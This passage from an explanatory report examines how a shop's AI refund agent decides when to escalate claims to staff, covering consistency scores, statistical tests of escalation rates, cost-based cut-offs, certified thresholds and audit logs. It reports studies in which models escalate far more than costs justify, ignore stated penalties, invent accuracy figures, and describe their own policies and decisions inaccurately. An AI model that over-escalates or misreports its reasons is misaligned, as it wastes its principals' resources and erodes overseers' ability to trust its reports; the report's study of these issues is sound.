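and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

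The study measured task success, not escalation, but the formula works for any yes-or-no result. An agent that escalates the coffee machine claim in 90% of runs scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Two runs of that agent give the same decision 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is 64% of the way from the 50% expected from coin flips to perfect agreement.

A high score doesn't mean an agent is right, since one that pays every fraudulent claim would score 1. Five runs are also too few to measure one task well. An agent with a 90% chance of escalating on each run would average 0.71 over five runs instead of 0.64, because a few runs often agree by chance.

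Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and don't always use the same one.

More recent models look better, at least on simple questions. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues published results for 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four similar ones. Each model answered every question six times without tools, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how often it would be right several times in a row.

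| Model | One try | All of four tries at the same question | All of four tries at each of four similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would have got all four tries right only about 91.5% of the time (0.978⁴). It actually did so 97.5% of the time, so it mostly fails on the same questions each time. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, lost 1.9 percentage points between the first two columns, compared with 0.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

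These scores are for correct answers to short questions, so they may not carry over to an agent that has to look up an order and talk to a customer. Still, they suggest that run-to-run variation is becoming a weaker argument against judgement conditions.

### Verifying a rate

The main objection to the argument is that someone can verify how often an agent escalates, even if nobody can predict a particular run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that correctness in such systems is often "distributional rather than point-valued". They compare an agent's tests to the "flaky" tests of ordinary software, which pass one day and fail the next although the program hasn't changed. Bhardwaj proposes testing whether the agent meets a requirement with at least a certain probability, instead of whether it produces a certain output.

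In the owner's test, the agent escalated in 18 of 20 runs, or 90%, but with so few runs the true rate could be quite different. Bhardwaj uses a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to show the range. For n runs with an observed rate p̂, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 20, this comes to (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70% to 97%. A more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives about 68% to 99%. The agent might therefore let through three such claims in ten or three in a hundred, and 20 runs can't show which.

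Bhardwaj's tests can pass, fail or be inconclusive. Suppose the owner wants the agent to escalate at least 85% of the time. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above 85% and fails if the whole interval is below. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and she needs more runs. If the observed rate stays at 90%, the result is inconclusive after 100 runs, but the agent narrowly passes after 200.

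For expensive claims, she may want to show that the agent misses fewer than 1% of the escalations it should make. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If she sees no misses in 299 runs, she can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. A test that allows for one miss needs 473 runs. She has to choose one of these tests in advance, because if she extends the shorter one whenever she sees a miss, her confidence will be lower than 95%.

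The cost of such a test depends mostly on the agent. Bhardwaj's experiments cost about three cents a run, so 299 runs would cost about $9. But Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, which would raise the cost of the same test to roughly $1,500 to $4,500.

The calculation assumes that each run has the same chance of a miss and that runs don't affect each other. It is better to spread the runs out, because three hundred runs in ten minutes on a quiet night may all share server conditions that may not hold on a busy morning. As with a confidence trigger, she has to repeat the test if the model or its instructions change.

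Repeating one claim 299 times also gives no evidence about other claims. If the agent always handles the same claim the same way, all 299 runs amount to a single observation. The owner could instead draw 299 different claims at random from those that ought to be escalated and run each one once. That would test the average miss rate for such claims, and would work equally well whether or not the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

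However, an average can hide a serious gap. Suppose gift cards make up 0.5% of the claims that should be escalated, and the agent misses every one. Its overall miss rate could still be below 1%, and there is a 22% chance that a random sample of 299 would contain no gift card claims. If the owner knows that gift cards attract fraud, she should test them separately.

The objection succeeds against the second half of the original argument. Although one run doesn't establish what the agent will do on the next, enough runs can establish how often it escalates, which is sufficient for many purposes. Anthropic relies on such a rate when it uses a classifier to block dangerous commands. A rate is less useful when a single miss would be a disaster. If 500 claims a month need a person and the agent misses 1% of them, the owner should expect about five misses a month, and she can't know in advance which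 claims they will be.

Despite this objection, Rule B still doesn't work as a rule, because counting misses requires knowing which cases the agent should have escalated, and under Rule B the owner still has to decide that herself.

### Repeatable answers to reworded requests

Suppose a provider offers the shop an agent that always does the same thing with the same input. The original argument would then no longer apply to Rule B, but the owner would hardly be better off. The agent might escalate every time a customer writes that her machine "arrived cracked" and pay every time one writes that it "came with a crack in it". Customers rarely send the same message twice, and the owner could find out what the agent does with a new message only by running it.

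Kelly and colleagues found similar failures. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family of four questions, it usually made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of a spatial puzzle and had little difficulty with the rest. The four versions could differ in small facts as well as in wording, so these results don't isolate the effect of rewording, but they do show that a model can be reliable on one question and fail on a very similar one.

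Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording more directly by giving agents five paraphrases of each task. Some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others, and many coped better with technical faults, such as a tool that returned an error, than with a new phrasing. Their measure probably understates the problem for a shop because it compares overall accuracy before and after the rewording. If a paraphrase turned one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, the two changes would cancel out. An owner can find out whether wording affects escalation by comparing the decisions claim by claim.

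Making an agent more repeatable may not make it more reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that removing randomness from the choice of tokens didn't consistently help agents that operate a computer. Small changes to the environment still caused failures, even when those changes were irrelevant to the task. One possible reason is that an agent with no randomness is less able to adapt when something looks slightly different.

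This problem affects Rule A's trigger for customers who want a person, because applying it requires reading the customer's message, but not its money trigger, which code applies by comparing the refund with $200.

The original claim is therefore wrong about the cause of Rule B's weakness, which is that its condition refers to the agent's own state. Run-to-run variation only makes the weakness easy to notice. Even when an agent behaves identically on identical inputs, nobody may be able to say what Rule B requires for a claim that the agent hasn't yet seen. Under Rule A, the owner can know exactly what the rule required each time, even if the agent's behaviour varies on identical inputs.

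If the recorded facts of a case don't settle whether a condition holds, nobody can use the rule alone to show that a particular run broke it. The owner can still check how often the agent escalates the claims she thinks it should escalate, which may be enough for some risks.

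## Choosing and adjusting a threshold

The owner's $200 limit is easy to apply, but she hasn't shown that $200 is the right amount. If the rule is adjustable, she can calculate a sensible limit from a few figures and update it when those figures change.

### What tuning requires

To tune a rule, its owner needs a setting to adjust, a way to measure the effect of adjusting it, and an effect that stays stable long enough to be useful. Rule A's money trigger meets all three requirements. The owner can adjust the limit and use last month's records to see what a new limit would have changed, and next month should be similar unless customers start buying different things.

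She can't calculate how many more escalations would result from changing Rule B from "if you seem unsure" to "if you seem at all unsure", because neither phrase corresponds to a quantity that anyone measures. The number should rise if it changes at all, but it might rise by two a month or by two hundred, and a count made with one model or prompt might not hold for another.

An instruction's wording can shift models in a predictable direction, but the size of the effect depends on the model. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reminded four models to consider the potential risk of each question before answering, then scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises serious mistakes more heavily. The reminder raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.144 and MiMo V2.5's by 0.103, but GPT-5.6 Luna's by only 0.012 and Qwen3.7 Plus's by 0.004. A simpler hint about refusing raised all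 four scores, by 0.069 to 0.127.

Encouraging agents to escalate can also make them escalate when they shouldn't. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on faults they couldn't get past. The agents typically had enough evidence of the fault after seven or eight steps, but then made another 39 tool calls on average. Giving them a tool for escalating to a person made them stop sooner, though how much sooner depended on the model. Encouraging them to use the tool risked making them hand off early on faults they could have fixed.

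To measure the effect of a setting, someone has to change only that setting. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes a system that maps school curricula. The system's escalation rate fell from 84.2% to 8.5% after an update that changed nine things at once, including the prompts and the model that judged the output, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

### A cut-off from two costs

Suppose a review costs c, an error costs w, and the agent's decision has a probability p of being right. Escalating costs c. Acting costs w if the decision is wrong, which is (1 − p)w on average. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

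c < (1 − p)w

or, rearranged,

p < 1 − c/w

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the cut-off is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If the agent acts on a decision with an 80% chance of being right, errors cost $4 on average, so a $5 review isn't worth it. At 70%, they cost $6, so the review is worth it. Only the ratio matters, so costs of $50 and $200 would give the same cut-off.

*Act or Escalate?* proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. If the agent overstates p by ten points, a 75% cut-off works like a 65% one. The agent will then act on a claim whose true chance of being right is 66%, at an average cost of $6.80, when a review would have cost $5.

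Shaikh (2026) proves a limit on such losses in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. At the cost-based cut-off, the average extra cost per case is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. If an error costs $20 and the average gap is ten percentage points, the limit is $2 per case. Shaikh studied small models that hand work to larger ones, but the same reasoning applies when the work goes to a person.

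### A refund limit from the same comparison

For a refund limit, the owner can use one error rate for every claim and let the cost of an error vary with the amount. Suppose a review costs her $6, and 3% of the agent's refunds are mistakes that lose the whole amount. Paying a refund of A dollars without a review then loses 0.03 × A on average, so a review is worthwhile when

0.03 × A > 6

which means when A is above $200. For the $240 coffee machine, the expected loss is $7.20, so a $6 review makes sense. For a $150 grinder it is $4.50, and the agent should just pay.

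This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If she catches only half, a review saves 0.015 × A on average, and the limit rises to $400. In general,

limit = review cost / (error rate × share of errors caught)

A worse reviewer should get fewer claims because each of her reviews is worth less. If fatigue is why she misses half the errors, reducing it may be better than raising the limit.

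Shaikh's more general rule is to escalate when p < q − c/w, where q is the chance of a right result after escalation. The agent is right on 97% of claims, so if a reviewer corrects half of the other 3%, q is 98.5% and the formula again gives a refund threshold of $400. If the reviewer corrects nothing, q is also 97%, and no refund is large enough to justify a review.

The owner has to estimate the error rate in advance, but the agent doesn't have to judge its own uncertainty when a claim arrives, because code can apply the limit using only the amount. Her estimate should come from a random sample that includes small refunds, because the claims that staff already review may not be typical. The error rate may also change once the limit is in place, since a swindler who learns the limit will ask for slightly less, such as $195.

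### Eight models and their implicit thresholds

The owner could also let the agent weigh the costs. *Act or Escalate?*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, tests how well models do this. It uses records of real human decisions on hotel bookings, loan applications, offensive Wikipedia comments and film ratings. Each model has to predict the outcome of a case, such as whether a lender approved a loan.

Most prompts included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model. For example, a prompt might include the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The AI model first made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. It then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy figure to measure how each model's escalation rate changed.

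A straight line fitted to each model's results gives the model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The prompts in these runs didn't mention costs, but the formula above gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Justified if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
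| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No ratio |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were certain to be right. This is partly because a straight line can't capture how some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose. But all eight models escalated less overall at higher accuracy, and the differences between models are too large for the fit to explain.

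If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold should be 75%, and none of the eight models has a threshold within five points of that. Neither size nor family predicts how cautious a model is, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

### Telling a model what errors cost

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating. They counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure, with and without extra reasoning.

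| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless its reasoning was also switched on. Either change alone helped GPT-5-mini, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off completely. Each decision can be calculated with one line of code, but even the best combination got about one in eight wrong.

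Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of a review. They tested the trained model on four kinds of decision, each with three ways of stating the costs. It chose the option with the lower expected cost every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. Its film decisions were all correct, although the training examples included none.

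But the trained model still had the accuracy figure in its prompt. Without it, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% on the two kinds of decision tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Such a guess does no harm when errors cost 50 times as much as reviews, because the cut-off is then 98% and any guess in that range leads to escalation. With a cost ratio of 4, the cut-off is 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

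The training therefore taught the model to apply a threshold, but not to estimate its own chance of being right. The owner can have code do the arithmetic and focus on the estimate, for example by checking how often staff have upheld similar decisions.

### Penalties that models ignore

Models do worse when they have to supply the estimate themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. But the models abstained hardly any more often as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

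Models scored better when code applied the threshold to their stated confidence. On a very hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, ten models averaged between −0.52 and −0.86 on a scale where abstaining every time scores 0. When the researchers applied the correct threshold to the same confidence figures in code, every score rose, to between −0.46 and just under 0, which was still worse than never answering. Code can enforce a threshold but can't correct an inflated confidence figure.

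Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same indifference to penalties in 11 leading models, then built the penalty into training. They trained separate copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. The copy trained with no penalty got about 15% of its answers wrong. Copies trained with penalties of 1 to 5 got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained mainly on hard puzzles. On mathematics problems, another model's wrong answers fell from 11.4% with no penalty to 2.75% with a penalty of 10, and at that penalty it abstained on about a third of the problems.

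The training penalty can be adjusted, but this is awkward because each value needs a new round of training. The penalty can also be set too high; at 20, the logic model stopped answering altogether. A single model given the penalty in its prompt became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose.

These results seem to conflict with *Act or Escalate?*, which found gains from stating costs. The most likely explanation is that its prompts also supplied an accuracy figure, but this is only a guess because the tasks and models differed too.

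### Finding the cut-off on labelled cases

Another way to choose a threshold is to try many cut-offs on cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest cost. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Performance Predictors* for content moderation, where a language model labels posts and videos and people check the doubtful ones. A second, much simpler model used the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had called the case inconclusive to estimate whether each label was right. The researchers chose the cut-off on one set of cases and measured costs on another, assuming that a review cost 64% as much as an error.

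For GPT-4o-mini's labels on a set of English texts, the reported cost fell from $127 with no escalation to $38 with the new method. Using the best simple signal, the gap between the two most probable labels, cost $132 and led to 331 escalations, compared with 148 for the new method.

These dollar figures exaggerate the saving. The formula charges for every error the system misses and also subtracts the avoided loss for every error it catches, so it counts the benefit of each catch twice. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated items are errors. The test set contained 150 errors, so at most 45% of the simple signal's 331 escalations could have caught one.

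The accuracy scores that Bachar and colleagues published imply that about 105 (71%) of the new method's 148 escalations were errors. If each catch counts once, the total cost is only about 7% lower than with no escalation. It is still roughly 40% lower than with the simple signal, but reviews this expensive leave little room to save money.

An owner who runs the same kind of search should add the cost of all reviews to the cost of all missed errors for each cut-off. She also needs the total without escalation, since a new cut-off can cost less than the old one and still cost more than having no escalation.

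### Thresholds with a guarantee

A cut-off may have done well on past cases only by chance. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) describes a method that accounts for this. For each possible cut-off, the method counts the decisions above it and the errors among them, then uses the Clopper–Pearson interval to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. It certifies the lowest cut-off whose upper limit stays within the chosen error budget. If no cut-off qualifies, a person handles every decision.

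Trying more cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Shen divides the permitted 5% risk of a false certificate among them. This can require much more data. The shop's owner needed 299 runs without a miss to show that a single rate was below 1%. If she were choosing among 20 cut-offs, she would need 597 error-free claims above the cut-off she picked.

Shen tested 11 small models on school science questions and on questions built around common misconceptions, with 200 labelled questions for each set. Of the 22 combinations of model and question set, only three could be certified as having an error rate of at most 20%, and none could be certified at 10%. One of the three was Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, which could answer almost all of them and got 8.1% wrong in the test. It could not be certified at 10% because 200 questions were too few to rule out a higher error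 rate.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses another method, called conformal risk control, which limits wrong actions as a share of all cases. Applied to the shop, it would work like this:

1. The owner runs the agent on 300 labelled claims and chooses a target of 6.5%.
2. She multiplies 301 by 0.065 and rounds down, which gives 19.
3. She lists the agent's wrong decisions in order of confidence and sets the cut-off at the 19th most confident. The agent acts only when its confidence is higher than that, so at most 18 of the wrong decisions would have gone through.
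4. The chance that the agent will wrongly act on a new claim is then at most 19/301, or about 6.3%.

The extra claim in 301 is the new one, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

Shen's guarantee limits the error rate among decisions that the agent makes alone, and it holds for 95% of the calibration sets that someone might draw. The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new cases, so an unlucky set of 300 claims could lead to a cut-off that lets through more than 6.3%. Both guarantees limit only average rates, so neither has to hold for a particular claim or kind of claim.

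Both methods work even if the confidence figures are poor, although a poor signal means more escalation or no certificate. Both need new cases that resemble the old ones. Shen assumes that all cases are independent draws from the same population. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). In the shop, exchangeability means that shuffling the new claims in with the old ones would not change the probabilities.

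The guarantees don't cover the people who receive the escalations. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a similar threshold for a model that grades answers. If the model is unsure, it searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it flags the answer for human review. But the researchers excluded the flagged answers instead of having people review them.

An agent can also meet a guarantee simply by escalating everything. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore first finds the thresholds that meet the risk limit, then chooses among them by weighing risk against the number of reviews and other interruptions.

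### When the costs are unknown

A cost-based cut-off depends on what an error costs, and many organisations don't have that figure. A wrong refund costs at least the amount refunded, but nobody knows exactly how much a business loses when it refuses an honest customer who then shops elsewhere.

A rough range for the cost of an error is often enough. If a review costs $5 and an error costs between $15 and $40, the cut-off lies between 67% and 87.5%. The owner can already decide whether to review every claim outside that range, and she can count the claims inside it before spending time on a better estimate. Any threshold implies a cost for errors, even if the owner never estimates one. An owner who leaves the decision to GPT-5-mini may be accepting a threshold which implies that an error costs about as much as two reviews.

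She could also set a target for accuracy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, choose the cheapest threshold that meets such a target on one set of cases, then freeze it and test it on another. Their target is for the agent and its reviewers together:

overall accuracy = share handled alone × agent's accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

Suppose the shop's agent handles 70% of claims alone and gets 95% of them right, while staff get 90% of the rest right. Overall accuracy is 93.5%. To reach a 93% target, the staff must get at least 88.3% of their claims right. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting this break-even figure whenever nobody has measured the reviewers. Their own test is stricter because it requires the lower end of a confidence interval to reach the target.

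The method was tested on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5% correctly, but to reach a modest target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference in staff time. The target still has to be justified, and choosing 76% over 90% is partly a judgement about how much harm errors do.

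People who can't put a dollar cost on a mistake may still be able to compare cases. Lei and colleagues showed judges four cases at a time, asked which mistake would matter most and which least, and combined the answers into a severity scale. Language models did most of the judging, and on a sample of 1,500 cases their ranking correlated at 0.71 with that of 25 people. A shop could rank its mistakes the same way, but it would need to put dollar costs on at least a few of them to convert the ranking into dollars.

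### Different cut-offs for different cases

A single cut-off, such as "escalate below 75%", has the flaw of treating a $20 refund like a $240 one. The cost formula avoids this because its cut-off depends on the amount of the refund. If a review costs $6 and an error loses the whole refund, the cut-off is 70% for a $20 claim and 97.5% for a $240 claim. Code can calculate it for each claim.

The error rate can also vary by type of claim. Suppose the agent is wrong on 1% of claims for the wrong size, 3% of claims for damage and 12% of gift card claims. If a review costs $6 and catches every error, the limits would be $600, $200 and $50. A rule with these limits is still checkable, like one with a separate limit for each type of goods, as long as the type of claim is an attested field.

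The value of a human review also depends on why the agent escalated. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When the agent escalated because it had reached its technical limits, human workers could generally make up for them, though it took extra time. They were much less successful when it escalated because the customer was already upset. Those chats took 40.8% longer than comparable chats handled by people from the start, and customers' ratings were 0.928 points lower. When workers stepped in before the system escalated, ratings fell by only 0.524 points. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that a shop should escalate early when a customer is getting angry.

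Each separate cut-off needs its own data. If gift cards make up 0.5% of claims, the owner would need 60,000 claims to collect 300 gift-card claims, which would take five years at 1,000 claims a month. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It sets a separate threshold and risk budget for each kind of field in an agent's tool requests, but kinds with too few examples share one threshold for high-risk fields. The owner could likewise group gift cards with other fraud-prone claims until she has more data.

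### When the mix of cases changes

A fixed threshold can stop meeting its error budget when the cases change. Shen took cut-offs that met a 20% error budget on the science questions and applied them to the questions about misconceptions. All five models exceeded the budget, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. The shop's claims are unlikely to change that much in a month, but a new product line or a fraud ring could raise the error rate considerably, and any guarantee would then no longer apply.

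The calculation is quick to repeat. If the error rate doubles from 3% to 6%, the refund limit falls from $200 to $100. If the review cost then rises from $6 to $9, the limit goes back up to $150. Shaikh points out that an agent's confidence threshold is similarly easy to adjust when the estimate of success is kept separate from the costs, because a change in costs then requires a new threshold but no retraining.

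Noticing the change is harder. ToolChain-CRC calculates a drift score while the agent works, and an alarm can make the agent stop, look for more information or escalate. The shop could start with something simpler, such as comparing each week's claims with earlier ones by amount, product and payment method. That would reveal a rush of gift card claims, but not a new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary business. To find such fraud, staff have to keep checking a random sample of the refunds the agent pays on its own.

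According to *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), an operator can change a threshold without altering the model, as long as someone records the change as operating policy. The owner should write down the date, the old and new limits, and the costs and error rate used to set them. If she lowers the limit to $100 in June without recording the change, a $180 refund that the agent correctly paid in May will look like a breach.

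## Reviewing an agent's behaviour after the fact

Someone who reviews that $180 refund in August needs to know that the limit was still $200 in May. She can avoid most mistakes of this kind by asking four questions in order:

1. Which rule was in force when the agent acted?
2. Did the rule's condition hold, given the facts at that moment?
3. Did the agent escalate?
4. Was the rule a good one?

Taking the questions in this order means the reviewer establishes what the rule required and what the agent did before looking for someone or something to blame. Reviewers can be tempted to start with blame because reviews usually follow a loss. What the rule required and what the agent did together put every case in one of four cells.

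| | The agent escalated | The agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Condition met | It followed the rule, for example by sending a $240 claim to staff | It broke the rule, for example by paying a $240 claim without asking |
| Condition not met | It escalated when it didn't have to, for example by sending a $90 claim to staff | It followed the rule, for example by paying a $150 claim |

Only one cell is a breach of Rule A, because the rule lists the cases that the agent must escalate but doesn't forbid it from escalating others. An agent that sends staff a $90 claim wastes their time but doesn't break the rule.

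The table leaves out how the case turned out, because the outcome helps the owner judge the rule, not whether the agent followed it. If the $150 claim was fraudulent, the owner should review the rule rather than the agent. If the $240 claim was honest but the agent paid it without asking, the agent broke the rule even though nobody lost money. The next such claim may be fraudulent, so the owner should fix the agent or enforce the rule in code.

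One bad refund doesn't mean the $200 limit is wrong. The owner weighed review costs against likely losses and accepted that some of the smaller refunds would be mistakes.

Under Rule B, a reviewer can't tell which row a case belongs in. Suppose the agent noted that a photograph was a little dark and then paid the claim. If the claim proves fraudulent, the reviewer will probably read the note as a sign of doubt and conclude that the agent should have escalated. The same note looks like ordinary thoroughness if the customer was honest. The reviewer ends up choosing the row based on the outcome, so every bad payment looks like the agent's fault and nobody has a reason to question the rule.

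Hiding the outcome from the reviewer would reduce hindsight bias, but she would still be judging how the agent seemed, and a colleague might judge it differently.

### What a record has to contain

A reviewer can answer the four questions only if the system stored the right facts at the time. The entry for the $240 coffee machine might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:32 |
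| Rule version | Refund rule, version 3, in force since 2 May |
| Facts read and their source | Refund requested: $240 (agent's request). Earlier refunds on the order: $0 (payment system). Failed identity checks: 0 (login service). Request for a person: none found (language model, with the customer's messages attached) |
| Value compared with the threshold | $240 + $0 = $240, limit $200: trigger met. 0 failed checks, limit 2: trigger not met |
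| Outcome | Agent's refund request paused and sent to staff |
| Model version | Model release of 20 April, agent instructions version 12 |
| Reviewer | Staff member 14 approved $240 at 10:51. Reason: "Crack visible in water tank" |

The last field follows AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which recommends logging each reviewer's identity, reasons and time of decision. To check whether the rule required the escalation, the owner also needs the rule version and the facts. She should keep the full text of every version, since a version number won't help her find the original wording if somebody has overwritten it.

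The entry should contain the values themselves, not just a link to the order. If the customer gets another $50 back in June, the order will show $290 in refunds, and a reviewer who looks it up in August will see that total rather than the one from May.

Code should write the log entry, for the same reason that a trigger should read attested fields. It should write one every time it checks the rule, including when the agent goes on to pay. Many systems log only escalations, which leaves the reviewer with no evidence about the half of the table where the agent did not escalate.

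Rabanser and colleagues point out that compliance is harder to audit when an agent's sequence of actions varies, as it can when the agent issues the same refund by different routes. Logging at the refund tool avoids much of this problem because every payment has to go through that tool. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* labels every piece of evidence its model receives with an identifier, such as the number of the business rule that produced it. Its developers also keep numbered versions of their prompts, so a reviewer can trace a decision to the evidence and wording behind it.

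### Replaying a new limit

These records also help show whether the rule was a good one. One way to use them is replay, which means applying an old or revised rule to recorded cases to see what it would have required. Suppose the owner has a log of 1,000 refunds and wants to know what would have happened with a limit of $350 instead of $200. For simplicity, assume no other trigger applied to any of them.

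| Total refunds on the order | Cases | Limit of $200 | Limit of $350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 or less | 880 | Agent pays | Agent pays |
| Over $200, up to $350 | 75 | Staff review | Agent pays |
| Over $350 | 45 | Staff review | Staff review |

Code can produce this table in seconds, because it only has to compare each stored total with the new limit. The new limit would cut escalations from 120 to 45. Staff have already reviewed the other 75 cases, and they changed the agent's decision in three of them. As far as they could tell, the remaining 72 escalations were needless.

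Three out of 75 is 4%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 11%. What the staff changed also matters. If they refused all three refunds, the 75 reviews saved more than $600 and cost $450 at $6 each, so the owner should keep the $200 limit. If they only deducted $20 from each refund for a missing part, the reviews saved $60 and the higher limit looks better. The log therefore has to include both the amount the agent requested and the amount the shop paid.

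She should also try the new limit on another month's log before adopting it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a similar precaution, in which developers replay old conversations to find failures, have people and AI review them, and then test any change to a rule or prompt on conversations they had set aside.

Replay can't show how swindlers would adapt to the new limit, because last month's log reflects the old one.

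The owner can't replay a change to Rule B this way, because she would have to rerun the agent on all 1,000 cases.

### The refunds that nobody reviewed

The replay shows nothing about errors among the 880 refunds of $200 or less, because the agent paid them and nobody checked. If the owner considers lowering the limit to $100, she can use the replay to count how many more cases her staff would have to review, but not how many mistakes they would find.

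This makes the log one-sided. Staff can easily tell from it that a limit is too low, because they see the needless escalations, but they can hardly ever tell that a limit is too high, because the missed escalations are among the refunds they never see. They will learn of a few when an account holder complains about an impostor, but customers who received too much money rarely write in.

A random sample fixes this. Suppose code picks 100 of the 880 refunds at random, and a member of staff reviews each one as if the agent had escalated it. If she would have changed two of them, the best estimate for all 880 is

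880 × 2/100 ≈ 18

The plausible range is wide, from about 5 to about 60, but the owner had no estimate before the sample. The details of the mistakes may be as useful as their number. If both mistakes involved gift cards, a separate trigger for gift cards would probably help more than a lower limit for everything.

Code should pick the sample because people tend to pick cases that look suspicious. That is a good way to find fraud, but it can't be used to estimate how common fraud is. Mixing the sampled cases, unmarked, with real escalations also helps staff judge both in the same way.

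If the owner does raise the limit to $350, her staff will no longer see the 75 cases a month between the two limits. She knows least about how the agent will do there without supervision, so she might sample one in five of them, compared with about one in nine of the smaller refunds. She then has to calculate each group separately:

estimated errors = Σ N_g × (x_g / n_g)

N_g is the number of unreviewed refunds in group g, n_g is the number sampled, and x_g is the number of sampled refunds that staff would have changed. With two errors in 100 of the smaller refunds and one in 15 of the larger, the estimate is 17.6 + 5, or about 23. Pooling the two samples would give the larger refunds too much weight and raise the estimate to 3/115 of 955, or about 25.

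All these figures depend on the staff's decisions being correct, so the owner should occasionally have a second person review the same cases without seeing the first decision.

### Asking the agent why it didn't escalate

Nothing ensures that an agent's explanation of a decision matches what led to it. If a reviewer asks an agent why it paid a $240 claim without escalating it, the agent will usually give a fluent answer, such as that the photograph was clear and the customer had a good history. But the model writes this answer in the same way as any other text.

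There is some evidence that models describe their own behaviour inaccurately. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their policies on 45 categories of sensitive or harmful request. The questions covered each model's default behaviour, when it refuses or complies, and whether a fictional or professional setting makes a difference. The study sorted the answers by type, such as a policy of always refusing or one with exceptions. Mittal then sent the models requests from those categories in fresh conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched their stated policies.

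| Model | Categories it claimed always to refuse | Categories with no testable policy | Behaviour matched stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 80% |
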